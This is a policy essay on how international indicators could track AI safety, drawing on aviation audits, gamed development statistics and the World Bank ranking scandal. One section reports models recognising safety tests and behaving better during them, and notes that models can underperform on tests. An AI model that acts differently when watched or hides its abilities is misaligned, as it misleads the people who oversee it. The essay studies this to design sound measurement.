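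The SDG rule for Tier I would also need changing. It counts countries and people, but a country's population has little to do with how many frontier models its companies build. Requiring data from half of all developers would not be much better, because with nine developers, five would satisfy the rule and the other four could include the least careful. For severe risks, Tier I should require data from every known frontier developer.

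### Could inspectors replace self-reporting?

Civil aviation uses outside audits as an alternative to letting governments assess themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, has run compulsory audits since 1999. Its auditors check whether each government has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing pilots, approving aircraft and investigating accidents, rather than inspecting every airline.

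The auditors work through a standard list of questions and mark each answer as satisfactory or not. They then calculate a score called effective implementation:

effective implementation = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 600 questions apply to a country and 420 of its answers are satisfactory, its score is 70%. Questions that do not apply are excluded, so a country without a certain kind of air service does not lose marks for having no rules about it. The remaining questions all count equally, however important they are. ICAO partly makes up for this by flagging significant safety concerns separately, so urgent problems are visible even when a country's score is high.

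A high score does not prove that a country has fewer accidents. ICAO tracks accident rates as a separate indicator and uses the audit score to judge progress on a different goal, stronger oversight by governments. Accidents are also too rare to test the score one country at a time. Suppose a country has 50,000 flights a year and two accidents per million flights, roughly the recent world average. It would expect one accident in ten years:

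50,000 × 10 × (2 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1

If a country can expect one accident in ten years, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−1), or about 37%. If flying there were twice as dangerous, the chance would be e^(−2), or about 14%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence about which risk the country faced. Comparing large groups of countries would help, but countries with high scores are often richer and may also have newer aircraft and better airports. The same confounding problem made it hard to test pandemic preparedness scores against COVID-19 deaths.

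Audits would still provide better evidence about oversight than national reviews do. For AI, auditors could check whether a regulator can demand a developer's test results, employs people who can interpret them and has used its powers in the past year. They could also compare the regulator's incident file with a sample of the developer's records. They could publish the result without the records, which would meet much of Anthropic's objection to disclosure.

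ICAO has advantages that an AI auditor would lack. Its auditors check countries against detailed standards developed over decades under a treaty, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Governments also have a commercial reason to do well, because the United States and the EU can restrict airlines from countries with poor safety oversight. A country with weak oversight of AI faces no similar penalty. AI also changes faster than aircraft, so an audit every few years could miss several generations of models.

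Non-binding goals would give inspectors no right to enter a country or a company, so the first audits would have to be voluntary. The countries most willing to accept them might not host any frontier developers. The framework could at least include a public record of whether the United States, China, Britain and France had each agreed to an audit. Compiling that record would require nothing from the companies.

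## How would governments, companies and AI models game the indicators?

Governments could introduce laws that change little, companies could publish only their best test results, and AI models could behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Gaming an indicator means improving its value without improving what it is meant to measure, and researchers have found many cases of this in development policy. Independent checks can expose false figures, but these checks are less reliable for AI models, because a model may behave differently when it detects one.

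### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down when a government tries to steer by them. Goodhart's law now has a wider meaning. Once rewards or penalties depend on a number, the number becomes a less reliable guide to whatever it was supposed to track, because people look for the cheapest way to change it. They can do this in several ways:

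| Kind of gaming | What people do | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Report a better figure than the true one | A regulator leaves serious incidents out of its yearly return |
| Cosmetic compliance | Meet an indicator's wording but not its purpose | A government creates a testing body and hires nobody |
| Substitution | Move effort from unmeasured results to measured ones | A testing body examines more models but stops checking whether developers fix the faults |
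| Pressure on the rater | Get the people who produce a score to change it | A government threatens to stop funding the agency that grades it |

An auditor can catch a false figure. Substitution is harder to catch because every published figure may be accurate.

### When money follows the figures

In 2000 Gavi, the vaccine alliance, offered poor countries a fixed payment for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). The payment depended on the governments' own records. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared such official records with independent household surveys.

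After the payments began, the official figures for DTP3 rose further above the survey figures. Over-reporting of measles vaccinations, which earned no payment under the scheme, stayed about the same. A general problem, such as an outdated estimate of the number of children, would have affected both vaccines. The scheme led to an overestimate of about 5% across 41 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. A country that had vaccinated 60% of its children would have reported 63%.

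In later data, from 2009 to 2013, Dolan and MacNeil (2017) found that official coverage figures exceeded survey figures by about as much for DTP3 as for four other vaccines (*Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*). Across 71 surveys matched with official records, the median official figure was 27 percentage points above the survey figure for DTP3 and 26 to 30 points above it for the other vaccines. These gaps may be too large, because the surveys counted only vaccinations that a family could prove with a card.

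The two findings are compatible, because Sandefur and Glassman measured how reporting changed when the payments started, whereas Dolan and MacNeil compared vaccines over a later period. But the later data suggest that official figures can be far too high even when nobody is paying for a particular result.

False figures can also start below the level of government. When African countries abolished fees for primary school, many began to pay schools a grant for each pupil they reported. Before the change, official enrolment was on average 2.4 percentage points above the survey figure. Afterwards, the gap grew by about 10 points. Official data for Tanzania suggested that the country had almost reached the MDG of primary schooling for all, while surveys found that one in six children aged 7 to 13 was not in school, according to the Center for Global Development.

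Some of this gap may have arisen without misreporting, because a child can register and then rarely attend, and free schooling may have made that more common. But Sandefur and Glassman conclude that schools misled their own governments, which then passed on the false figures. An AI regulator that relied on developers to report their own incidents could also pass on false figures in good faith. Those figures would tend to be too low, since both the developer and the government look better when there are fewer incidents.

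### Moving effort to what counts

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a strong reward for those tasks can be worse than no reward at all, because the worker neglects the rest.

Suppose an AI testing body has 100 hours a week. It spends x hours testing new models, which an indicator counts, and y hours checking that developers have fixed earlier faults, which no indicator counts. Both tasks are equally useful, and the first hours spent on each achieve more than later ones:

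true benefit = √x + √y, where x + y = 100

The managers, however, care about their own reward, in which testing has a weight of a:

managers' reward = a√x + √y

They do best when moving one more hour between the tasks would gain them nothing. That happens when x ÷ y = a², which gives these results:

| Weight on testing (a) | Hours testing | Hours checking fixes | Measured result (√x) | True benefit |
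|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no indicator) | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Doubling the weight raises the measured result by 26% and lowers the true benefit by 5%. A target can still do good overall if it brings in more resources. With 12 extra hours a week, the body in the second row would produce slightly more true benefit than it did before the indicator existed, though it would still neglect the checks.

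*The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) looked for substitution in 114 countries between 1980 and 2010. The MDGs had a target for primary schooling but none for secondary schooling. After 2000, primary enrolment grew faster and the gap between primary and secondary enrolment widened, as the theory predicts.

The gap can widen even when secondary enrolment improves. If primary enrolment rises from 60% to 80% and secondary enrolment from 30% to 35%, the gap grows by 15 points. When Bisbee and colleagues examined secondary and higher education separately, they found no clear change after allowing for aid. They also do not claim that the MDGs caused the pattern. The study is therefore decent evidence that governments favoured primary schooling, which the MDGs measured, but weak evidence that they cut secondary schooling.

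Substitution isn't always harmful, either. Bisbee and colleagues point out that some rulers would otherwise spend public money on services for a small elite, and that enrolling more primary pupils eventually allows more children to go on to secondary school.

Primary enrolment generally grew less, and the gap widened less, where governments were more open or democratic, although the results varied with the statistical method. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that such governments already answer to their voters and have less freedom to rearrange services for an international audience. If AI targets worked the same way, they would most influence secretive governments, whose figures are the hardest to check.

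Bisbee and colleagues review more direct examples from research on American schools. Under the No Child Left Behind law, elementary schools moved better teachers from the early grades, which the law did not evaluate, to the grades it did. Where a school's target depended on its pupils' previous scores, teachers made less effort in one year to leave room for improvement in the next.

Governments could game an AI baseline in the same way. If a target measured progress from 2027, a country could postpone tests it was ready to run that year and count them as progress in 2028. A baseline year that had already ended would prevent this, if data for that year existed.

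### Level A for a bill and a meeting

A government might have to do little to get a good grade in the World Internet Conference's assessment. To reach level A on the first indicator, which covers AI laws, policies and ethical rules, a country needs at least one of six kinds of legal rule and at least one of two kinds of regulatory action.

One of the six is weaker than the rest because it includes bills that have only been submitted to the legislature. The regulatory action can be a single meeting about a specific AI product. A government could therefore meet the stated conditions for level A by introducing a bill it never intended to pass and calling in one chatbot company for a meeting. The World Internet Conference describes countries at level S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

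The conditions can also put countries in the wrong order:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | A bill before the legislature | A binding law in force across the economy |
| Regulatory action on a specific product | One meeting | None |
| Level | A | B |

Country B has far stronger law, and its regulator may have found no product that needed investigating.

More than half of the 24 countries reached level S or A on this indicator. That does not mean any of them gamed it. The assessment carries no reward, so they had little reason to, but a UN target would give governments one. If diplomats borrowed this indicator, they could count only laws in force, though a government halfway through passing a serious law would then get no credit. Alternatively, they could give credit for a bill but let that credit expire if the bill had not become law within two years.

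### Pressure on the rater

A government that cannot easily change its own figures may try to influence the people who calculate the score. The World Bank ended its Doing Business ranking, which had encouraged many countries to reform their business rules, after Bank staff altered the data.

In 2017 Chinese officials repeatedly complained to the Bank that their country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital at the time, and China was one of the shareholders whose support it needed. The draft of the next edition put China lower, at 85th. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe how managers looked for a way to raise the rank:

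- Adding Hong Kong's data would have moved China up to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
- Using only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai would have raised the ranks of similar countries too.
- Changing three of China's data points, including its credit for a law on secured loans, added almost one point to its score and returned it to 78th.

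The staff chose the loan law because experts disagreed about its effect, so they could defend the change. The law was unique to China, so the change would not affect any other country's score.

Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from aides to the Bank's president led to the changes. They found no proof that the president ordered the changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. In *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva on the Report on Investigation*, Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept her in office. Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the Fund's board said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role.

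Staff also altered the 2020 edition so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Most of the employees Machen and colleagues interviewed raised this conflict of interest. Staff feared for their jobs, so they made changes they knew were wrong and didn't tell senior managers about their concerns until the official they feared most had left. The World Bank (2021) paused the ranking after staff reported the irregularities in June 2020, and ended it in September 2021.

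An agency that graded countries on AI safety would face similar pressure if it depended on money from the United States or China. Published yes-or-no questions would give its managers less discretion over the results than expert grades would, but somebody must still decide whether a particular law counts as "binding", and one changed answer can move a country up a level.

### How companies could improve their numbers

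A developer can inflate a model's safety score without falsifying any data by running a test several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose the model's true score is 80, and random variation gives individual results a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs the test ten times, the best result will be about 84.6 on average.

Developers can also test a different version of a model from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta's announcement said the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which was not the version people could download. The leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety, but a safety score could mislead in the same way. An indicator should identify the exact version tested and require developers to publish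 every test run.

Developers could also improve an indicator by changing which models count. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model. This was reasonable, because the company had more capable models, but developers could use the same argument to inflate an indicator. If 10 of 25 models had been tested and developers reclassified ten of the untested ones as minor updates, the tested share would rise from 40% to 67% without any new tests.

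Safety commitments are especially easy to revise, because the company that makes the promise also controls its wording. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said four leading developers were "moving the goalposts" by weakening their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

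A company can have honest reasons for such a change. It may learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or conclude that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But even an indicator that counted promises kept, rather than frameworks published, would be easy to game. A company that made ten promises and broke two would score 80%, but if it first deleted the two it was going to break, it would score 100%.

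A country's score can hide the same weakness. The World Internet Conference's disclosure indicator gives countries credit when their companies sign or publish safety commitments. Only level S requires reports on whether the companies carry them out, so a country could keep an A even if a company weakened its promises. A framework could prevent this by archiving each commitment, judging the company against the original text, and printing the company's reasons for any change alongside.

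Companies will also challenge indicators that make them look bad, and sometimes they will be right. Mistral, which received a failing grade from the institute, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This is a legitimate dispute about what to measure, because a test of the model alone would miss those controls. But users can also remove controls, so the argument does not justify leaving open models out of the index.

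### When a model recognises a test

An AI model can behave differently during a safety test if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 assessment found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Developers describe the problem in system cards, which they publish to document a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some experiments. This is stronger evidence than the model's remarks alone, because it suggests that recognising the test had improved the results.

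The effect on an indicator depends on how many tests the model recognises:

measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the share of tests that the model recognises, t is how often it misbehaves in those tests, and u is how often it misbehaves otherwise. Suppose t is 1% and u is 5%, and the model never mistakes real use for a test:

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
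|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 1.4% | 5% |

If newer models recognised more tests, the indicator would improve by almost three-quarters without people being any safer. Testers could in principle calculate the true rate from the measured one, but they would need to know what share of the tests the model recognised, and a small error in that share would change the result considerably. A measured rate of 1.4% implies a true rate of 5% if the model recognised 90% of the tests, but 3% if it recognised 80%. Testers cannot get the share from the model's written remarks, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

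A model can behave better in tests than in ordinary use without planning to deceive anyone. Its training may have rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that resemble tests, and that behaviour may not carry over to others. The effect on the data is the same whether or not the model intends to deceive. Tests can also understate a model's dangerous skills if it performs below its real ability, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards.

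A numerical target could make evaluation awareness worse, since developers would train and check their models against whatever test counted. A target for reducing evaluation awareness would also be risky. If developers had to reduce how often a model mentioned being tested, the easiest way would be to get it to stop mentioning tests, even if it still recognised them.

### What reduces gaming?

**Audits** work best against false reporting. If 5% of a regulator's incident files are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

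1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

An inspector cannot check a file that nobody created. Household surveys solved this problem for vaccinations because they did not depend on clinics' records. AI inspectors would similarly need another source, such as developers' system logs or reports from hospitals.

Gavi eventually ended its payment scheme and moved towards better checks, which *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) called important and increasingly feasible. The Center for Global Development recommends that national statistics offices check other ministries' data, though it notes that only 12 of the African Union's 54 members had autonomous statistics offices. The evidence from vaccines and schools shows that outside data can expose false figures, but not how far the prospect of an audit makes officials more honest.

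To shield the rater from pressure, Machen and colleagues recommend written procedures, regular outside audits, open data and a ban on sharing ranks outside the team before the report is final. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but the Bank ended the ranking before it could try them. The ban on sharing looks especially useful, because managers could not have stepped in to protect China's rank if they had not known it.

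**Paired indicators** address substitution by measuring what people might neglect as well as what they are rewarded for. In the testing body example, giving equal weight to tests and fixed faults would restore the 50–50 split. A pair can also help separate the effect of payments from ordinary errors, as the measles figures did for Sandefur and Glassman. Pairing cannot protect anything that can't be measured, and each pair adds to the cost of collecting data.

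**Rotating tests** make it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. The evidence that keeping questions secret helps is thin, since Akhtar and colleagues had too few benchmarks with secret questions to tell. New questions may also do little to prevent evaluation awareness if the model recognises the test by its style rather than its content.

**Separating scores from rewards** removes much of the motive to game them. The vaccine and school figures became more inflated after money was tied to them, which is good evidence that rewards encourage false reporting. But a score without consequences may change nothing. Bisbee and colleagues similarly argue that vague goals are harder to game but also less likely to influence governments. The countries that passed trafficking laws did so partly because a failing grade was embarrassing.

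A better approach is to keep the public grade but base payments on the quality of the data. The Center for Global Development suggests paying countries for more complete and accurate statistics. An AI framework could likewise pay countries for a working system for recording incidents, with the same amount for five incidents as for fifty. Countries would then have no financial reason to hide incidents, though they might still do so to protect their reputation.

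For AI models, the most useful check would combine an audit with a paired indicator. Inspectors would measure misbehaviour in tests and in a random sample of real conversations or tasks, with protection for users' privacy. If the rate were 1.4% in tests and 5% in real use, they would know that the tests understated misbehaviour, even if they could not tell why. This would work only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample, so it could not show how a model would behave in a rare situation where it could cause a catastrophe.

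## Who would choose, run and revise the framework?

No existing body could choose, run and revise the framework alone. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the UN cannot test frontier models. The main network of state testing institutes can, but China was not a founding member. The UN and technical bodies would probably have to split the work, with a UN forum adopting the goals and targets while the technical bodies define the indicators, collect the data and replace outdated tests.

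### How the UN chose its indicators

States agreed on the SDG targets first, and statisticians then had to find indicators for wording they could not change. The UN Statistical Commission created the IAEG-SDGs to do this in March 2015, with members from national statistical offices. UN agencies had led the equivalent group for the MDGs but became observers in the new one, and this change caused friction for some time.

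The group had nine months to turn 304 provisional indicators into a complete framework. Experts from international agencies had proposed the indicators, and statistical offices in 70 countries had quickly assessed them. Between August and December 2015 the group held three open consultations and received over 12,000 comments from more than 400 organisations. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year.

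The task was officially technical, but IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that some governments told their experts to oppose politically sensitive indicators. UN agencies also lobbied national ministries to support indicators whose methods the group doubted. The pressure eased as the members got used to working together.

Charities, academics and companies had little say at first. They had to prepare a joint statement for the end of each session, so they could not disagree with one another or respond to the discussion. Their access later improved, and campaigners helped secure an indicator on deaths in conflict.

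Political pressure would probably be stronger for AI, because a few governments host nearly all the companies whose models the indicators would cover. A host government could tell its expert to block any measure on which its companies do badly. One safeguard would be to require experts to publish a technical reason for every objection. Governments could still invent reasons, but other experts could then challenge those reasons.

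### Who runs an indicator?

The custodian agency for an SDG indicator looks after the method and the data, calculates global totals and helps countries produce their figures. It often gets no extra money for this work.

Before an agency publishes a figure about a country, the country should have a chance to check it. This check, called country validation, matters most when the agency has adjusted national data or filled a gap with a model. In the early years, agencies and countries had no clear procedure for settling disagreements, and some disagreements prevented publication. Some requests for validation got no useful answer because the statistical office lacked a specialist in the subject or the agency had an outdated mailing list.

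Validation by governments would be useful for AI, since researchers who rely on public documents can easily miss a law or a testing programme. But it would also let governments press for a better result, as Chinese officials did with the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. A custodian could reduce this risk by showing each government the facts about it but not its grade. It could also set a deadline for replies, then publish on time and print any disagreement beside the figure. Developers would also need a chance to check the data, because much of it would be about their models.

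### What the UN's statisticians would do differently

The IAEG-SDGs makes small changes to the indicators every year and carried out larger reviews in 2020 and 2025. The 2025 review deliberately kept the framework the same size, rejected proposals that lacked an agreed method or enough data, and allowed changes only in exceptional cases. Countries had already spent money collecting the existing data, and replacing any indicator risked interrupting the data used to track trends.

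In its 2026 review of the whole process, the group recommends a smaller core of global indicators, which countries and regions could supplement with their own. It also wants measurement experts to have a formal advisory role before governments settle the targets. It wants future frameworks to define "country-led", because choosing an indicator and producing, validating and reporting its data are all different jobs.

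Statisticians have an interest in recommending a larger role for themselves, but many SDG targets lack a number, which supports their case. Giving them too much influence, however, could produce a framework that covers only what is easy to measure, as the MDGs largely did. Experts should therefore be able to tell negotiators that a target is unmeasurable or expensive, but not to veto it. The IAEG-SDGs accepts that statisticians should not set political goals.

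Most of the relevant experts on AI are people who test models. Few of them work in national statistical offices, and many work for the developers. Those employees' knowledge would be hard to do without, but they would be helping to design tests of their own employers' products. Experts from public institutes and universities could take evidence from them and make the decisions.

### Which body could take on AI safety?

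There are five main candidates:

| Body | Members | What it can contribute | Who is likely to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly summaries of research | Governments that wanted more influence over it, and critics of its links to technology companies |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Political agreement on priorities | The United States |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries | Incident data and a system for company reports | China and many developing countries |
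| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Kenya | Joint tests and shared methods | China, and countries with no testing institute |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | At least 34 signatories, including China, Russia and Brazil | Help for countries that want to build AI capacity | The United States and some of its allies |

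**The UN scientific panel on AI** produces a report every year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel is fast enough to warn that an indicator has become outdated, but its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its reports. Its mandate is to summarise existing research, so it could not run tests itself.

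When governments created the panel, they disagreed about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted some government guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while the Global North firmly opposed any channel for political influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Its author, Tony Oweke, negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also writes that the founding resolution did not explain how the panel should set its own rules, because governments could not agree on more detail.

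**The Global Dialogue** has the widest membership. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But Semafor's *Token diplomacy* noted that the leaders of America's frontier developers stayed away from that week's AI meetings in Geneva.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the two co-chairs found emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None is specifically about testing frontier models or keeping them under control, which partly reflects what governments asked for. In consultations for the Dialogue, governments put building capacity first, while nearly every other group put safety first, according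 to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than their predecessors. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

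A common understanding that independent testing is a priority would be close to a goal, and governments could add targets later. But universal forums tend to settle on whatever nobody objects to. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) calls this the central tension, since the same broad membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy. The Dialogue also has a mandate for only one more meeting, and the panel's mandate lasts three years. Both would need extensions before they could oversee targets for 2030 or later.

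**The OECD** already has much of what it would need to collect data, including its incident monitor, a standard way of classifying incidents, and a framework through which AI companies voluntarily report on their risk management. It would be a natural choice to manage an indicator on incidents. But China is not a member, and many developing countries might distrust an OECD indicator, as they distrusted the OECD's goals before the MDGs.

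**The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science**, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has the strongest technical capacity of the five. Its members have run joint tests, and that experience would help it design the tests behind an indicator. China could reasonably reject a test's results for its own companies if it had no part in designing the test. The network could start by inviting Chinese experts to repeat its tests on open models, which would require no access to anyone's secrets.

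The **World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)** is the newest candidate. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

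No major Western democracy was among WAICO's founders, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it mainly as a way to provide infrastructure and build capacity in the Global South. At a Brookings meeting a week after the signing, speakers called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also thought it had few African members, but Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African countries among the founders. WAICO has barely begun work, so it is too early to dismiss it. It could help its members set up incident reporting, but it has no record of testing models, and Western governments would be unlikely to accept its judgements of their companies.

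Splitting the work between several bodies has some support. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a network can respond to AI better than a central authority, because the rest of the network can continue if one part fails. But a network could leave nobody responsible for a missing figure. To avoid this, each SDG indicator has a named custodian, and an AI framework could have the same arrangement even if its custodians belonged to rival organisations.

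### What the main governments want

The United States opposes global governance of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. The administration prefers partnerships between free-market economies. In June it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement that treats AI mainly as an economic opportunity.

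Yet the United States already does some of the testing that a framework would count. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and ruled out compulsory licences. American officials and experts might therefore help to define a good test through the network of testing institutes, even if their government refused to endorse a UN goal or sign up to a target.

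China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). China gives up fairly little by supporting the UN while the UN asks little of Chinese companies. A better test of its position would be whether it let foreign experts examine a Chinese model before release.

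The EU wants AI governance to rest on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared countries' statements in Geneva and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law. China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their joint statement. Japan's statement didn't either, so the division is not simply between rich democracies and everyone else.

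Developing countries mostly want access to AI and the means to govern it. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. *Dialogue as Governance* argues that access is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. If so, that is another reason to pair safety targets with help for poorer countries.

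Many of these countries do not want to choose between the United States and China. Within about a month, Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Governments like Kazakhstan's could be useful sponsors of a framework, because neither side could easily dismiss it as the other's project.

### Could the United States and China agree on anything?

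Eight of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades have American or Chinese owners, so agreement between the US and Chinese governments would matter more than most UN votes. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

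Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The September deal could help a global framework, because two governments that warn each other about AI incidents need a shared definition of an incident. Other countries could use the same definition for an indicator. However, the two governments may want to keep their warnings secret, and an indicator relies on published figures. They could start by publishing only the definition and the yearly number of warnings.

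A deal between the United States and China would be quicker than a UN framework and would cover most frontier developers, but it would give other countries no say and no way to check whether the two were complying. At the Brookings meeting, participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems. This suggests pursuing the deal and the UN framework at the same time, with the UN ready to adopt whatever definitions the two governments can accept.

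### How can an indicator stay the same when the tests keep changing?

An indicator has to stay the same long enough to show a trend. The SDGs' five-year gap between major reviews suits maternal mortality, whose definition hardly changes, but it is much too long for AI tests, since many benchmarks saturate in under two years.

Economists face a similar problem with inflation, because people stop buying old products and start buying new ones. They measure the old and new sets of products over the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. Testers could do the same:

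linked result = new result × (old result in the overlap year ÷ new result in the overlap year)

Suppose an indicator measures how often leading models give dangerous help, and testers introduce a harder test in 2029:

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the old test | 8% | 4% | Not used |
| Failure rate on the new test | Not used | 12% | 9% |
| Linked result | 8% | 4% | 3% |

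Without the overlap, the published rate would jump from 4% in 2029 to 9% in 2030, and models would seem to have become more than twice as dangerous. The linked rate instead falls by a quarter, as the rate on the new test did.

Linking works only if the two tests measure roughly the same thing, and it becomes unreliable when models rarely fail the old test. If models fail only two of 1,000 old questions in the overlap year, one more failure would raise every later linked result by 50%. Testers should therefore introduce the new test while models still fail the old one fairly often.

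Errors also build up each time a test is replaced. If each link between an old test and its replacement has an independent error of about 10%, the error after ten links is about 32% (10% × √10). A framework that changed its tests every year could reliably show whether models had improved since the previous year, but not how they compared with models from a decade earlier. Retesting a few old models would help, if developers kept them available to testers after withdrawing them from sale.

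The body that changes a test should not be the one that sets the target. The SDGs already separate these powers to some extent, and an AI framework could go further:

| What changes | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and targets | Governments | Every five years |
| The definition of an indicator | A committee of national experts | Once a year |
| The questions and tasks in a test | The custodian agency | Whenever the test stops being informative |

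Governments could then set a target for how hard it should be to defeat a model's safeguards, without having to negotiate over each method of attack. The custodian would have considerable power, because an easier test would make every country look better. The custodian should have to announce any change to the test, and the reasons for it, before anyone sees the new results, and publish results from both the old and new tests for the period when they overlap.

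This arrangement cannot deal with a danger that nobody foresaw when governments wrote the targets. To cover such dangers, the scientific panel could have the right to propose an emergency indicator, which the custodian would publish without a target until the next political review.

### Should AI safety join the goals after 2030?

Formal negotiations on what follows the SDGs are due to start at the General Assembly in autumn 2027 (Koehler, *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030*, 2026). In the Research Institute for Sustainability's *The Post-2030 Agenda* (2026), Mark Lawrence finds it hard to imagine a serious new agenda that ignores AI's opportunities and risks. He also says diplomats have been cautious about discussing a successor, partly because they fear weakening efforts to meet the current goals.

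An AI goal in the new agenda could use the existing system of national reviews and statistical offices. It would also let countries bargain across subjects. A developing country with little interest in frontier testing might support the goal in return for help with electricity or internet access.

The main drawback is time. States took about three years to negotiate the SDGs and almost two more to adopt the indicators. At the same pace, talks that began in autumn 2027 would produce goals in late 2030 and indicators in mid-2032. AI safety would also compete for attention with poverty, health and climate change in the same agenda, which the United States might reject as it has rejected the SDGs.

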